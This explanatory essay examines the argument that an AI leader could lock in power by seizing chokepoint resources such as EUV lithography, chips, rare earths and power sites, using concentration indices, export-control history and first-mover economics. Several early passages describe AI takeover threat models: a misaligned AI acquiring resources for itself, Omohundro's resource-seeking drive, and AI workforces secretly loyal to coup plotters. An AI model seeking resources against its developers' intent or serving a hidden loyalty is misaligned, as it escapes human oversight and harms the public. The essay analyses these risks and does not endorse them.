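# Concentration of power through early control of strategic resources in AI scenarios

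## The argument and where it comes from

Researchers on AI risk worry, among other things, that advanced AI might concentrate power, leaving a few people, organisations or machines in charge of decisions that many now share. In one version of this worry, an actor with better AI than anyone else might use its temporary lead to take control of supplies that every rival needs, such as chips, energy, minerals or the resources of space. It might then remain more powerful than its rivals even after they had caught up in AI technology.

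William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that countries or companies at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody had yet exploited. The leading country or company might secure rare earth minerals or semiconductor materials, or buy land and sign exclusive deals for the best power-generation sites, before others recognised their importance. It might build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where ownership is legally unclear but a physical presence is hard to dislodge. It could also file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape regulation while it still had the influence to do so. Later entrants might then find it practically impossible to catch up.

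This argument takes up one paragraph of a long paper, and that paragraph includes no worked example and no estimate of how likely the scenario is. The argument rests on several claims, which a reader can accept or reject separately.

### AGI, compute and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable cognitive work that people can do. Definitions vary, and MacAskill and Moorhouse require it to outperform at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Neither definition requires a body, but opening a mine or building a power station takes physical work as well as cognitive work.

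Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while the computation available for running finished models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Running a model of any given quality was also getting roughly ten times cheaper each year. Multiplying the last two figures gives their main estimate, that the world could run about 25 times as many AI "workers" of fixed ability each year as the year before. They estimated that the number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year.

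An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress drives further progress. AI researchers that are themselves software find better algorithms, which produce more capable AI researchers, and the cycle repeats without anyone having to build a new chip. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research. It accelerates if every doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance over many rounds. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold gain and later gains keep shrinking, the result is a short burst of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the photocopier as an example of this second pattern. The Xerox 914 of 1959 made research a little faster, presumably including research on photocopiers, but no explosion followed. They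 put the chance that progress in AI will accelerate at roughly even.

Minerals and land enter the argument through the "industrial explosion", in which AI-directed robots and factories build more robots and factories. Human labour has always limited how fast industry could expand. Once machines can replace it, the argument goes, industry can keep doubling until natural resources become scarce. An actor that expected this would have a reason to acquire those resources early.

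### Who might take control

Four kinds of actor appear in this literature, and they raise different questions about motive and means. The earliest to be proposed was a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system might gather resources for itself.

A company could also use early control of AI resources to gain power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* says that the leading developers also understand their systems better than the officials who regulate them. It warns that a firm with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

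Governments have their own reasons to want a lead in AI, and some say so openly. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) quotes President Trump's declaration that America started the AI race and "is going to win it". A government could also become dominant without plotting to. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether the leading country could become dominant through economic growth alone, without aggression or breaching international norms. It considers a single company less likely than a country to do this, but still a "strikingly plausible" candidate.

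The fourth actor is a small group, possibly one person, inside a company or a state. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. They are dangerous because their workforce of AI systems could be loyal to them alone, in some cases secretly, and because they have access to capabilities that nobody else has.

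These categories overlap in practice. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional firm, Apex AI, that automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of being overtaken by China, places all American AI development under one classified council. Apex uses its early lead to obtain three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the compute behind American AI, the council produces economic models that predict collapse, and the attempt fails. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright but have no need to. It would be hard to say whether a company, a government or a small group had won power.

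### From AI drives to human power

The argument began as a claim about AI systems themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published February 2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and that one of these is to acquire resources. In a short talk in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. Space, time, free energy and matter would help it play more chess, as they help with almost any goal, so a capable enough robot would try to get them, by default without regard for whom it hurt.

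Omohundro's argument gives a motive but does not explain how any one system would get far enough ahead to act on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). He coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, and asked whether the front-runner in AI would obtain one.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano came closer to the claim about resources that same year, in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He wrote that the most realistic routes to such an advantage seemed to depend on abrupt changes in which resources matter. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources at today's valuation could hold 90% after a drastic revaluation. Christiano thought this was not too likely, and said the change would have to be fast and others would have to fail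 to see it coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse's leader, who buys up minerals and power sites before anyone else grasps their worth, depends on the same two conditions.

By 2025 much of the attention had shifted to power in human hands. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued against the view that everything depends on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They treated AI takeover as one challenge among many and placed the early capture of resources under a separate heading, alongside automated armies, military coups and the concentration of wealth. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI-enabled coups, showed that the AI takeover scenario needs little change to describe a human coup. In both, people develop superhuman AI. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned, wants power and seizes it for itself, while in a coup a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them. *Extreme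 power concentration*, a map of the field posted on the forum LessWrong, includes this comparison and assumes throughout that AI reliably does what its operators want. On that assumption alignment offers no protection, because the AI's obedience makes it useful to the people taking control.

Economists soon took up the subject. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, examines when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would compound. The title deliberately echoes Bostrom but changes the meaning. A decisive economic advantage is a regime in which economic feedback widens an early lead until the follower, the actor trying to catch up, cannot restore the balance, so a large lead at one moment is not enough.

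The field is still small; 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of extreme, AI-driven concentration of power. But general surveys of AI risk now include it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, has a separate category for the centralisation of power, though the category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, a much milder problem than permanent dominance.

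### The argument in five premises

Put together, these strands make an argument with five premises.

1. Some actor gains a lead in AI. Somebody is always ahead, so the lead has to be large enough, or last long enough, to act on.
2. The lead lets that actor take control of resources that others need. Better AI has to turn into ownership or physical possession, whether through money, foresight, faster construction or force.
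3. Rivals and governments do not stop it. They may not notice in time, or they may notice and lack the means or the will.
4. The control lasts. It has to outlive the technical lead that produced it, and in the extreme case it becomes lock-in, an arrangement that will persist for a very long time with little chance of being undone.
5. The result is a catastrophe distinct from other AI risks. It must be bad enough to count as a catastrophe, and it must not be merely AI takeover or ordinary monopoly under another name.

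Premise 2 distinguishes this argument from related ones. Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration by three conditions: AI enables a few actors to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched. Any AI-enabled route to power satisfies the first condition, including a coup or a propaganda machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the reasoning behind different opinions on AI risk, finds seven speakers who reason from concentrated AI to mass surveillance and then to possibly permanent authoritarian control, without relying on scarce resources. Someone could therefore reject premise 2 and still fear a dictatorship built on AI.

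The conclusion depends on all five premises, so the argument is less likely to hold than any single premise. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a one in three chance of holding. At 50% each, the chance falls to about 3%. These probabilities are conditional because the premises are linked. A leader that is years ahead will find it easier to buy what it wants, resist attempts to stop it, and keep its gains, so a very large lead would make premises 2, 3 and 4 all more likely.

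Premise 5 is partly a matter of definition. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. A stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove counts as existential even if no one dies in its creation. Concentration of power alone meets neither definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

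A sceptic about AI progress would start by doubting premise 1. If AI's abilities level off, or if automating AI research yields only a small burst of improvement, no developer gets far enough ahead, or stays ahead long enough, for the other premises to matter. 80,000 Hours lists both possibilities among the reasons why power might remain distributed. Part of this disagreement is now the subject of a bet. In August 2026, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person, adjusted for inflation, would rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one partner staked $240,000 that it would not. At those odds MacAskill's side should expect to profit if the probability is above 20%, so the bet does not commit him to thinking that such growth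 is likely.

An economist could accept the lead and still doubt premise 2. Owners of a mine or a power site can raise their prices when a rich buyer appears, and high prices give everyone else a reason to find new supplies or do without. Premise 4 faces a similar objection. In one of the two views RAND contrasts, early advantages erode as rivals invest, imitate and reallocate their resources. Many economists would object even earlier in the argument. Forethought concedes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly, and without faster growth a leader is much less likely to outgrow everyone else.

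A political scientist would see premise 3 as the weak point. People who hold power today will fight to keep it, and taking it from them has always required the cooperation of soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall. *Extreme power concentration* summarises research on coups, which treats them as coordination problems for this reason and attributes democracies' resistance to them to legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people able to refuse. Supporters of the argument reply that a workforce of obedient machines would remove the need for this cooperation. That reply applies better to a coup than to a purchase of mining rights, which is legal, may take place in several countries at once, and involves no orders that soldiers could refuse.

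## Strategic resources and chokepoints

A strategic resource, in the sense this argument requires, is an input that gives its holder power over rivals. It must meet five conditions: rivals need it, there is too little to go round, the holder can exclude others, substitutes are poor, and new supply is slow to arrive. The shortage must last roughly as long as followers would take to catch up. Air, for example, is indispensable and has no substitute, but nobody can corner it because there is plenty.

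Johannes Späth argues in *The Great AI Game* (2026) that the United States and China are competing for the best models, while other states can get AI good enough for their purposes without building such models themselves. If that is right, withholding the newest chips hurts China far more than it hurts a country content to use a model built elsewhere.

### Six candidates

| Resource | Do rivals need it? | Is it scarce? | Can the holder exclude others? | Are substitutes poor? | Is new supply slow? |
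|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Electricity | Yes | In places | Only locally | Yes | Yes |
| Rare earths | Yes | After refining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Yes | Partly | Poorly | Partly | No |
| Skilled people | Yes | Yes | No | For now | Yes |

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon, are the clearest chokepoint. Makers of leading-edge chips depend on them, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds them. Advanced chips are nearly as clear a case. According to Piyush Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, a single firm sells about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, and factories in Taiwan make 92% of leading-edge logic chips. It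 is harder to deny rivals access to chips than to lithography machines, because chips are small enough to smuggle and their owners can rent them out over the internet.

Nobody could corner the electricity supply, since many companies in every large country generate power from many fuels, but grid connections are scarce. Akimitsu reports that a typical new generator in the United States waits about five years to connect, up from under two in 2008, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. A site that already has power is therefore a strategic resource on a small scale. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, the leader signs exclusive deals for the best sites. Those sites are the right target, but the leader would have to secure them in a great many places to shut everyone else out.

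Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. The ores are fairly widespread, but few countries refine them. Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, are roughly a tenth as strong as the neodymium magnets they would replace. Recyclers collect fewer than 5% of the magnets in discarded products.

Data is a weak chokepoint because its owner cannot fully exclude competitors from it. A developer can keep its training data secret, but it sells its models' answers to the public, and competitors can train their own models on those answers, which is called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes one such project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated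 them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, so the original developer keeps some advantage.

Skilled researchers are hard to control because nobody owns them and they can leave quickly for a better offer. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. AGI could do the researchers' work itself, so their strategic value would fall just as the leader in AI pulled ahead.

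### Control, ownership and market share

Controlling a resource means deciding who may use it and on what terms, and the legal owner does not always make those decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. They choose what the chips compute until the lease ends, when that choice returns to the owner. Long-term contracts for memory chips give buyers similar control over factories owned by other companies.

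Owners can also lack full control over their resources. A Malaysian company may own Nvidia chips and still need the US government's permission to rent large numbers of them to a Chinese customer. Suppliers can also govern customers in which they own no shares. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) calls this "private governance", in which terms of service and technical standards work like rules that the customer cannot negotiate. He sees the greatest risk to people's rights where the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and there is no effective review.

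A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few actors that one of them can cut others off. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than anyone else, but this share does not give it a chokepoint, because a developer it turns away can try Amazon or Microsoft. Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that control of a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, and gives three examples: the dollar is involved in nearly 90% of foreign-exchange transactions, Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths. Even a 90% share would give little lasting power if the remaining suppliers could expand within months, so how quickly supply can expand needs a separate test.

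### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the participants' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three firms have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. For ten firms with 10% each, it is 10 × 100 = 1,000. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum. Squaring gives extra weight to large shares, so a market with one large firm and nine small ones scores higher than a market with ten equal firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 2.6 for the three-firm market. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

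Akimitsu applied this index to each layer of the AI supply chain, from finished models down to minerals, using public sources as of July 2026. Where a source groups smaller participants together, the study omits their squared shares, which amounts to assuming that they are many and tiny. Each score is therefore a lower bound. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory into a working accelerator, so that layer scores 90² = 8,100. If a single rival held the other 10%, the true figure would be 8,200.

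| Layer | Unit | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Firms | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Firms | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Firms | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firms | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | Countries | China, 79% | 6,241 |
| Advanced packaging | Firms | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | Countries | China, 90% | 8,100 |
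| Graphite processing | Countries | China, 93% | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | Countries | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | Firms | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |

ASML, TSMC and China's refiners hold the tightest chokepoints, and the leading AI companies start out as their direct or indirect customers. To control those chokepoints, an AI company would have to buy the suppliers, build replacements for them or persuade a government to coerce them.

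Putting firms and countries in one ranking makes the slope look steeper than it is. China's refining companies would score lower if the study counted them separately, because the score is a sum of squared shares, and dividing a share among several owners always reduces that sum. Counting by country makes sense when one government can stop all of its companies from exporting, as China's can. The choice of unit matters just as much for AI models. The production of frontier models scored around 490 in 2025 when counted by developer, but 5,539 in the incomplete figures for 2026 when counted by country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

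Control of minerals also becomes more concentrated at each stage from reserves to processing. For rare earths, Akimitsu finds a concentration index of 3,394 for reserves, 5,054 for mining and 8,100 for processing. For graphite, the figures are 1,833, 6,114 and 8,649. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of each but produces very little of either. A leader would therefore do better to buy refineries than deposits, because rivals have the most alternatives at the reserves stage.

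### Who owns the world's AI compute

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Stead and Hobbs report a share of over two-thirds for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, which looks somewhat too high because Meta and Oracle both own a good deal of the 71%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly 25%, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

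On these figures, Google contributes 25² = 625 to the index. If the other four companies split their 46% evenly and the remaining 29% belongs to many small owners, the total is roughly 1,150. The most uneven split that keeps Google in the lead gives less than 1,700. Compute ownership is therefore probably below the American threshold for high concentration when measured by company, but far above it when measured by country, because the five American firms' combined 71% alone contributes 5,041.

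China can use more compute than Epoch's figure suggests, because the figure leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in May 2025 China had 15% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (linked groups of AI chips) and the United States had about 75%. These shares use a different measure from Epoch's and an earlier date.

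The developers of the most advanced models use much less compute than the large owners hold. Epoch AI's median estimates are that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, though the margins of error are wide enough that DeepMind may have used the most. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users and purposes. A developer that pulled far ahead would not automatically control that compute, but it could bid for a great deal of it.

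### From a hub to a weapon

Control of a supply stage becomes political power when a government uses it to make others comply. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how this happens in global networks for money, information and goods, which tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut its adversaries off (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman tested this on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, and on the internet. They chose cases that differed in how far American jurisdiction extended and in whether the United States had domestic institutions able to exploit it.

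*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result of exploiting a chokepoint as a "bargaining advantage over others in a contained system". An AI leader aiming at dominance would need much more than that. China and the United States have used chokepoints against each other in recent years, and their experience gives some idea of how much such an advantage can achieve.

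### China's rare-earth controls

In 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals important to chipmaking, and in 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025 it imposed case-by-case licences on seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. In October it added five more and, for the first time, asserted control over foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. The United States had long used similar rules for semiconductors (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

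The controls soon brought concessions. Farrell and Newman's *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025) says that the April restrictions were crippling the American car industry and that US officials acknowledged giving ground on semiconductors to get relief. Synopsys and Cadence could again sell chip-design software in China, as could Nvidia its H20 chip. China had used its control of minerals to regain access to American chip technology. It also persuaded Washington to roll back tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence*. The mineral controls were only partly responsible for that, since China had also put pressure on farm states by closing its market to American goods.

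After showing what its export controls could do, China suspended many of them. It paused the October measures for a year after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. China also extended its suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), but the ban on sales to American military users stands. The April licences also remain in force. Short extensions let China maintain the threat of restrictions without losing sales or driving buyers to seek alternatives, as a full embargo would.

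The targets of China's export controls have been slow to adapt. Manufacturers had already reduced their use of rare earths, which Akimitsu puts at nearly 30% less per unit than in 2010. The US Department of Energy estimates that a doubling of the price would cut the heavy-rare-earth content of certain magnets by about 43%. Finding new supply has been harder. It is too early to see much response to the 2025 controls, but China still accounted for about 99% of primary gallium production two years after it began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023.

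### American chip controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but its policy has changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government eased restrictions on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China by reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

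In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its chip export controls again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, and the new rule aims to stop them from using this to get around the limits on imports (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 H100s. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer over several buildings. Centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia,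 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American-headquartered buyers.

The United States has gained a large advantage in hardware, though some of it comes from American companies' enormous spending. China's share of the world's AI compute has been shrinking, and a new US chip rule may slow Chinese developers further. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Moonshot AI expects to go a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has already delayed its next flagship model, partly because of better American safeguards against distillation, and the chip rule could push the launch into 2027.

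Chinese companies have adapted to the controls in at least four ways. Some bought smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate of more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s in 2024, with a wide margin of error. Others rented chips abroad. Companies also turned to domestic chips, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. Finally, developers used distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries' models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025, and American organisations 68. These counts don't measure the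 models' quality, but they show that four years of controls have not pushed China out of the field.

The controls have constantly needed extending because each adaptation opened a new gap. They also affect third parties. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while Asian data centres were looking for American tenants to replace Chinese ones. If the controls caused that fall, they made compute cheaper outside China while making it scarcer for China, which is what the holder of a chokepoint would want.

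US controls on chips did not protect the country from China's controls on metals. Henry Farrell writes in his post *The twilight of tech unilateralism* that the United States must prepare for a world in which it is no longer the only power with chokepoints. An AI leader would face the same difficulty if it controlled one vital input but depended on others for the rest.

### Prices and new supply

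Economists object to premise 2 on the grounds that high prices bring new supplies and substitutes, and this fits some markets well. Battery makers, for example, have turned to lithium iron phosphate, which contains no cobalt. Its share of the electric-vehicle battery market rose from about 10% in 2020 to more than 55% in 2025. If every chokepoint eased like this, early control of a resource would bring a few years of high profits, followed by a glut.

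Data centres can be built much faster than chip plants or mines. In 2024, xAI converted an existing factory building in Memphis into its first large data centre in 122 days. TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and didn't reach volume production there until late 2024. A new mine takes a decade or more from discovery to first production. Even if the deposit is already known, construction takes four to five years. A follower that loses access to an input remains exposed until the slowest step in replacing it is complete. An AI leader could therefore lose its technical advantage within a year and still control scarce supplies for several more, though that control would be far from permanent.

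Substitution between materials can also fall short of expectations. Analysts long expected manufacturers to replace copper with aluminium once copper cost three times as much, but the price ratio has been above 3.5 for most of the past five years without a general switch.

Prices carry a weak signal when the input is a tiny part of the product's cost. Akimitsu expresses this with a standard result from economics, where *C* is the cost of a product, *pᵢ* the price of an input and *θᵢ* the share of the cost that goes on that input:

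∂ ln *C* / ∂ ln *pᵢ* = *θᵢ*

A 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by *θᵢ* per cent. If gallium made up 0.01% of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip about 0.09% more expensive, assuming the chipmaker used the same amount. The chipmaker would hardly notice that increase but would immediately notice a missed delivery of gallium.

The same arithmetic also weakens the monopolist's position, because a chipmaker could pay ten times the Chinese price for gallium from elsewhere with little effect on its total costs. Gallium is not rare. It occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, an intermediate product, while recovering almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc streams could yield five times current production. Investors stay away because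 they fear that Chinese producers will cut their prices until any newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all gave up production when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. A government could remove that fear at modest cost by guaranteeing to buy the output.

Gallium has almost the highest index in the supply chain but may be one of its easier chokepoints to break. EUV lithography scores only slightly higher but would be far harder to replace, because a competitor would have to reproduce ASML's technology as well as pay for a factory. These estimates assume today's construction methods. If AI-directed robots could build a refinery or a chip plant in months, followers would overcome these chokepoints much sooner, unless only the leader had the robots.

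## First-mover advantage

A first-mover advantage is how much more an actor gains by moving early than it would have gained by waiting. Suppose a company earns $100 million by opening up a market, but would have earned $120 million by letting a rival open it and then copying the product. Its first-mover advantage is minus $20 million, even though it is making money and is ahead of everyone else.

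Researchers usually compare pioneers with followers because they can't observe how a pioneer would have done had it waited. This mixes the effect of moving early with the effect of whatever strengths allowed the pioneer to move early. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2023 proposal by Richard Makadok and Kubilay Cirik to compare the pioneer with an estimate of how its own business would have done had it not pioneered. According to New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain (RAND 2023)*, a 2023 RAND study of military planning for space similarly measures the advantage against the outcome an actor could expect from waiting, which depends on how the adversary would respond.

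A lead means only that a company is ahead today, whatever the reason. A monopoly is a market with one seller, and that seller may have entered late. Google, Microsoft and Facebook all grew very large after following other companies into their markets. An AI leader might buy power sites early and then prosper for years because it had better engineers. Premise 2 holds only if the early purchase itself makes a difference.

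### Why moving first can pay, and why it often doesn't

The standard account is Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's 1988 research review, *First-Mover Advantages*, which identifies three sources of advantage. A pioneer can gain technological leadership by learning from experience or by winning a patent race. It can acquire scarce assets before its rivals do (preemption). It can also benefit from switching costs, the money and trouble it takes a customer to move to another supplier. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

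Each of these sources of first-mover advantage has a counterpart in AI. A developer can keep its methods secret, but secrecy protects a lead poorly in a fast-moving field, where rivals have many chances to overtake it. Switching costs look low so far. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, describes ChatGPT and Claude as "fairly interchangeable" in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). Some legal scholars expect network effects to be stronger, because a popular model brings in data that its developer can use to improve it, which attracts more users. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, the purchase of minerals and power sites is an example of preemption.

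Lieberman and Montgomery gave as much attention to the disadvantages of being first as to the advantages. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's spending and wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A new technology can also let them get around the pioneer's advantages. Pioneers tend to adapt slowly because they have money tied up in old equipment and don't want to undercut their own products.

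Transitron, an early semiconductor company, paid too little attention to the industry's move from germanium to silicon, a far more abundant element. Anyone who had cornered germanium to control the future of electronics would have ended up with a material that most chipmakers no longer needed.

An early mover can also fail because the products it depends on are not ready. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) describes a study of several generations of the lithography machines that print chips. Toolmakers that pioneered a new generation failed when other companies had not yet solved problems with the masks and light-sensitive chemicals that the machines needed. A leader in AI that bought thousands of power sites before it could get chips to fill them would have a similar problem.

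### How pioneers have fared

Many studies find an advantage for pioneers, but the result depends heavily on how researchers measure success. Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon reviewed 66 published tests in 1997, and 54 of them supported a first-mover advantage. Tests based on market share were much more likely to support one. When VanderWerf and Mahon excluded those tests and several other questionable designs, the evidence for an advantage disappeared.

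The evidence for a first-mover advantage is weaker for profits than for market share. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study in which pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. In another study, of 36 product categories, 47% of pioneers failed, compared with 8% of early market leaders. Lieberman and Montgomery dispute some of that study's classifications, such as counting Xerox as a late entrant to copying when it pioneered plain-paper copying.

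Competitors also respond faster than they used to. Among 46 major product innovations, the average time before a rival entered the market fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for those introduced between 1967 and 1986. Edwin Mansfield reported in 1981 that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent, and that they copied 60% of patented innovations within four years.

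In the encyclopedia entry *First Mover Advantage*, Lieberman (2010) writes that preemption, or acquiring resources ahead of rivals, is appealing in theory but "seldom confers a large advantage in practice". This should lower confidence in premise 2. However, he was generalising about ordinary commercial markets, where few resources meet all five conditions for a strategic resource. His claim allows for exceptions such as EUV lithography.

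Samsung shows how a company can keep an early advantage when technology changes quickly. It entered successive generations of memory chips first, earned high profits before rivals arrived, and spent those profits on being first to the next generation. Keeping a lead this way is harder than being first once and then relying on the assets gained.

### Outbidding a rival for a vital asset

The economic case for preemption rests on a 1982 result by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery. They found that an established monopolist will usually pay more than a would-be entrant for something both need, such as a patent or a mine.

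Suppose a monopoly is worth 100 to the incumbent, but if an entrant wins the asset, the two firms will share the market and earn 40 each. The incumbent would lose 100 − 40 = 60 if the entrant won, so it will pay up to 60 for the asset, while the entrant will pay up to 40. The incumbent can therefore buy the asset for slightly more than 40 and keep almost 60, rather than the 40 it would earn by sharing. It can outbid the entrant because competition would lower prices and reduce the firms' total profit from 100 to 80.

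Now suppose there are two equivalent assets and the entrant needs only one. To keep the entrant out, the incumbent would have to buy both at 40 each. That would mean spending 80 to protect 60, so it does better by letting the entrant in.

Both cases follow from one inequality. Let *M* be the value of the monopoly, *D* the value to each firm of sharing the market, and *n* the number of equivalent assets, any one of which would let the entrant in. Preemption pays only if

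*M* − *D* > *nD*

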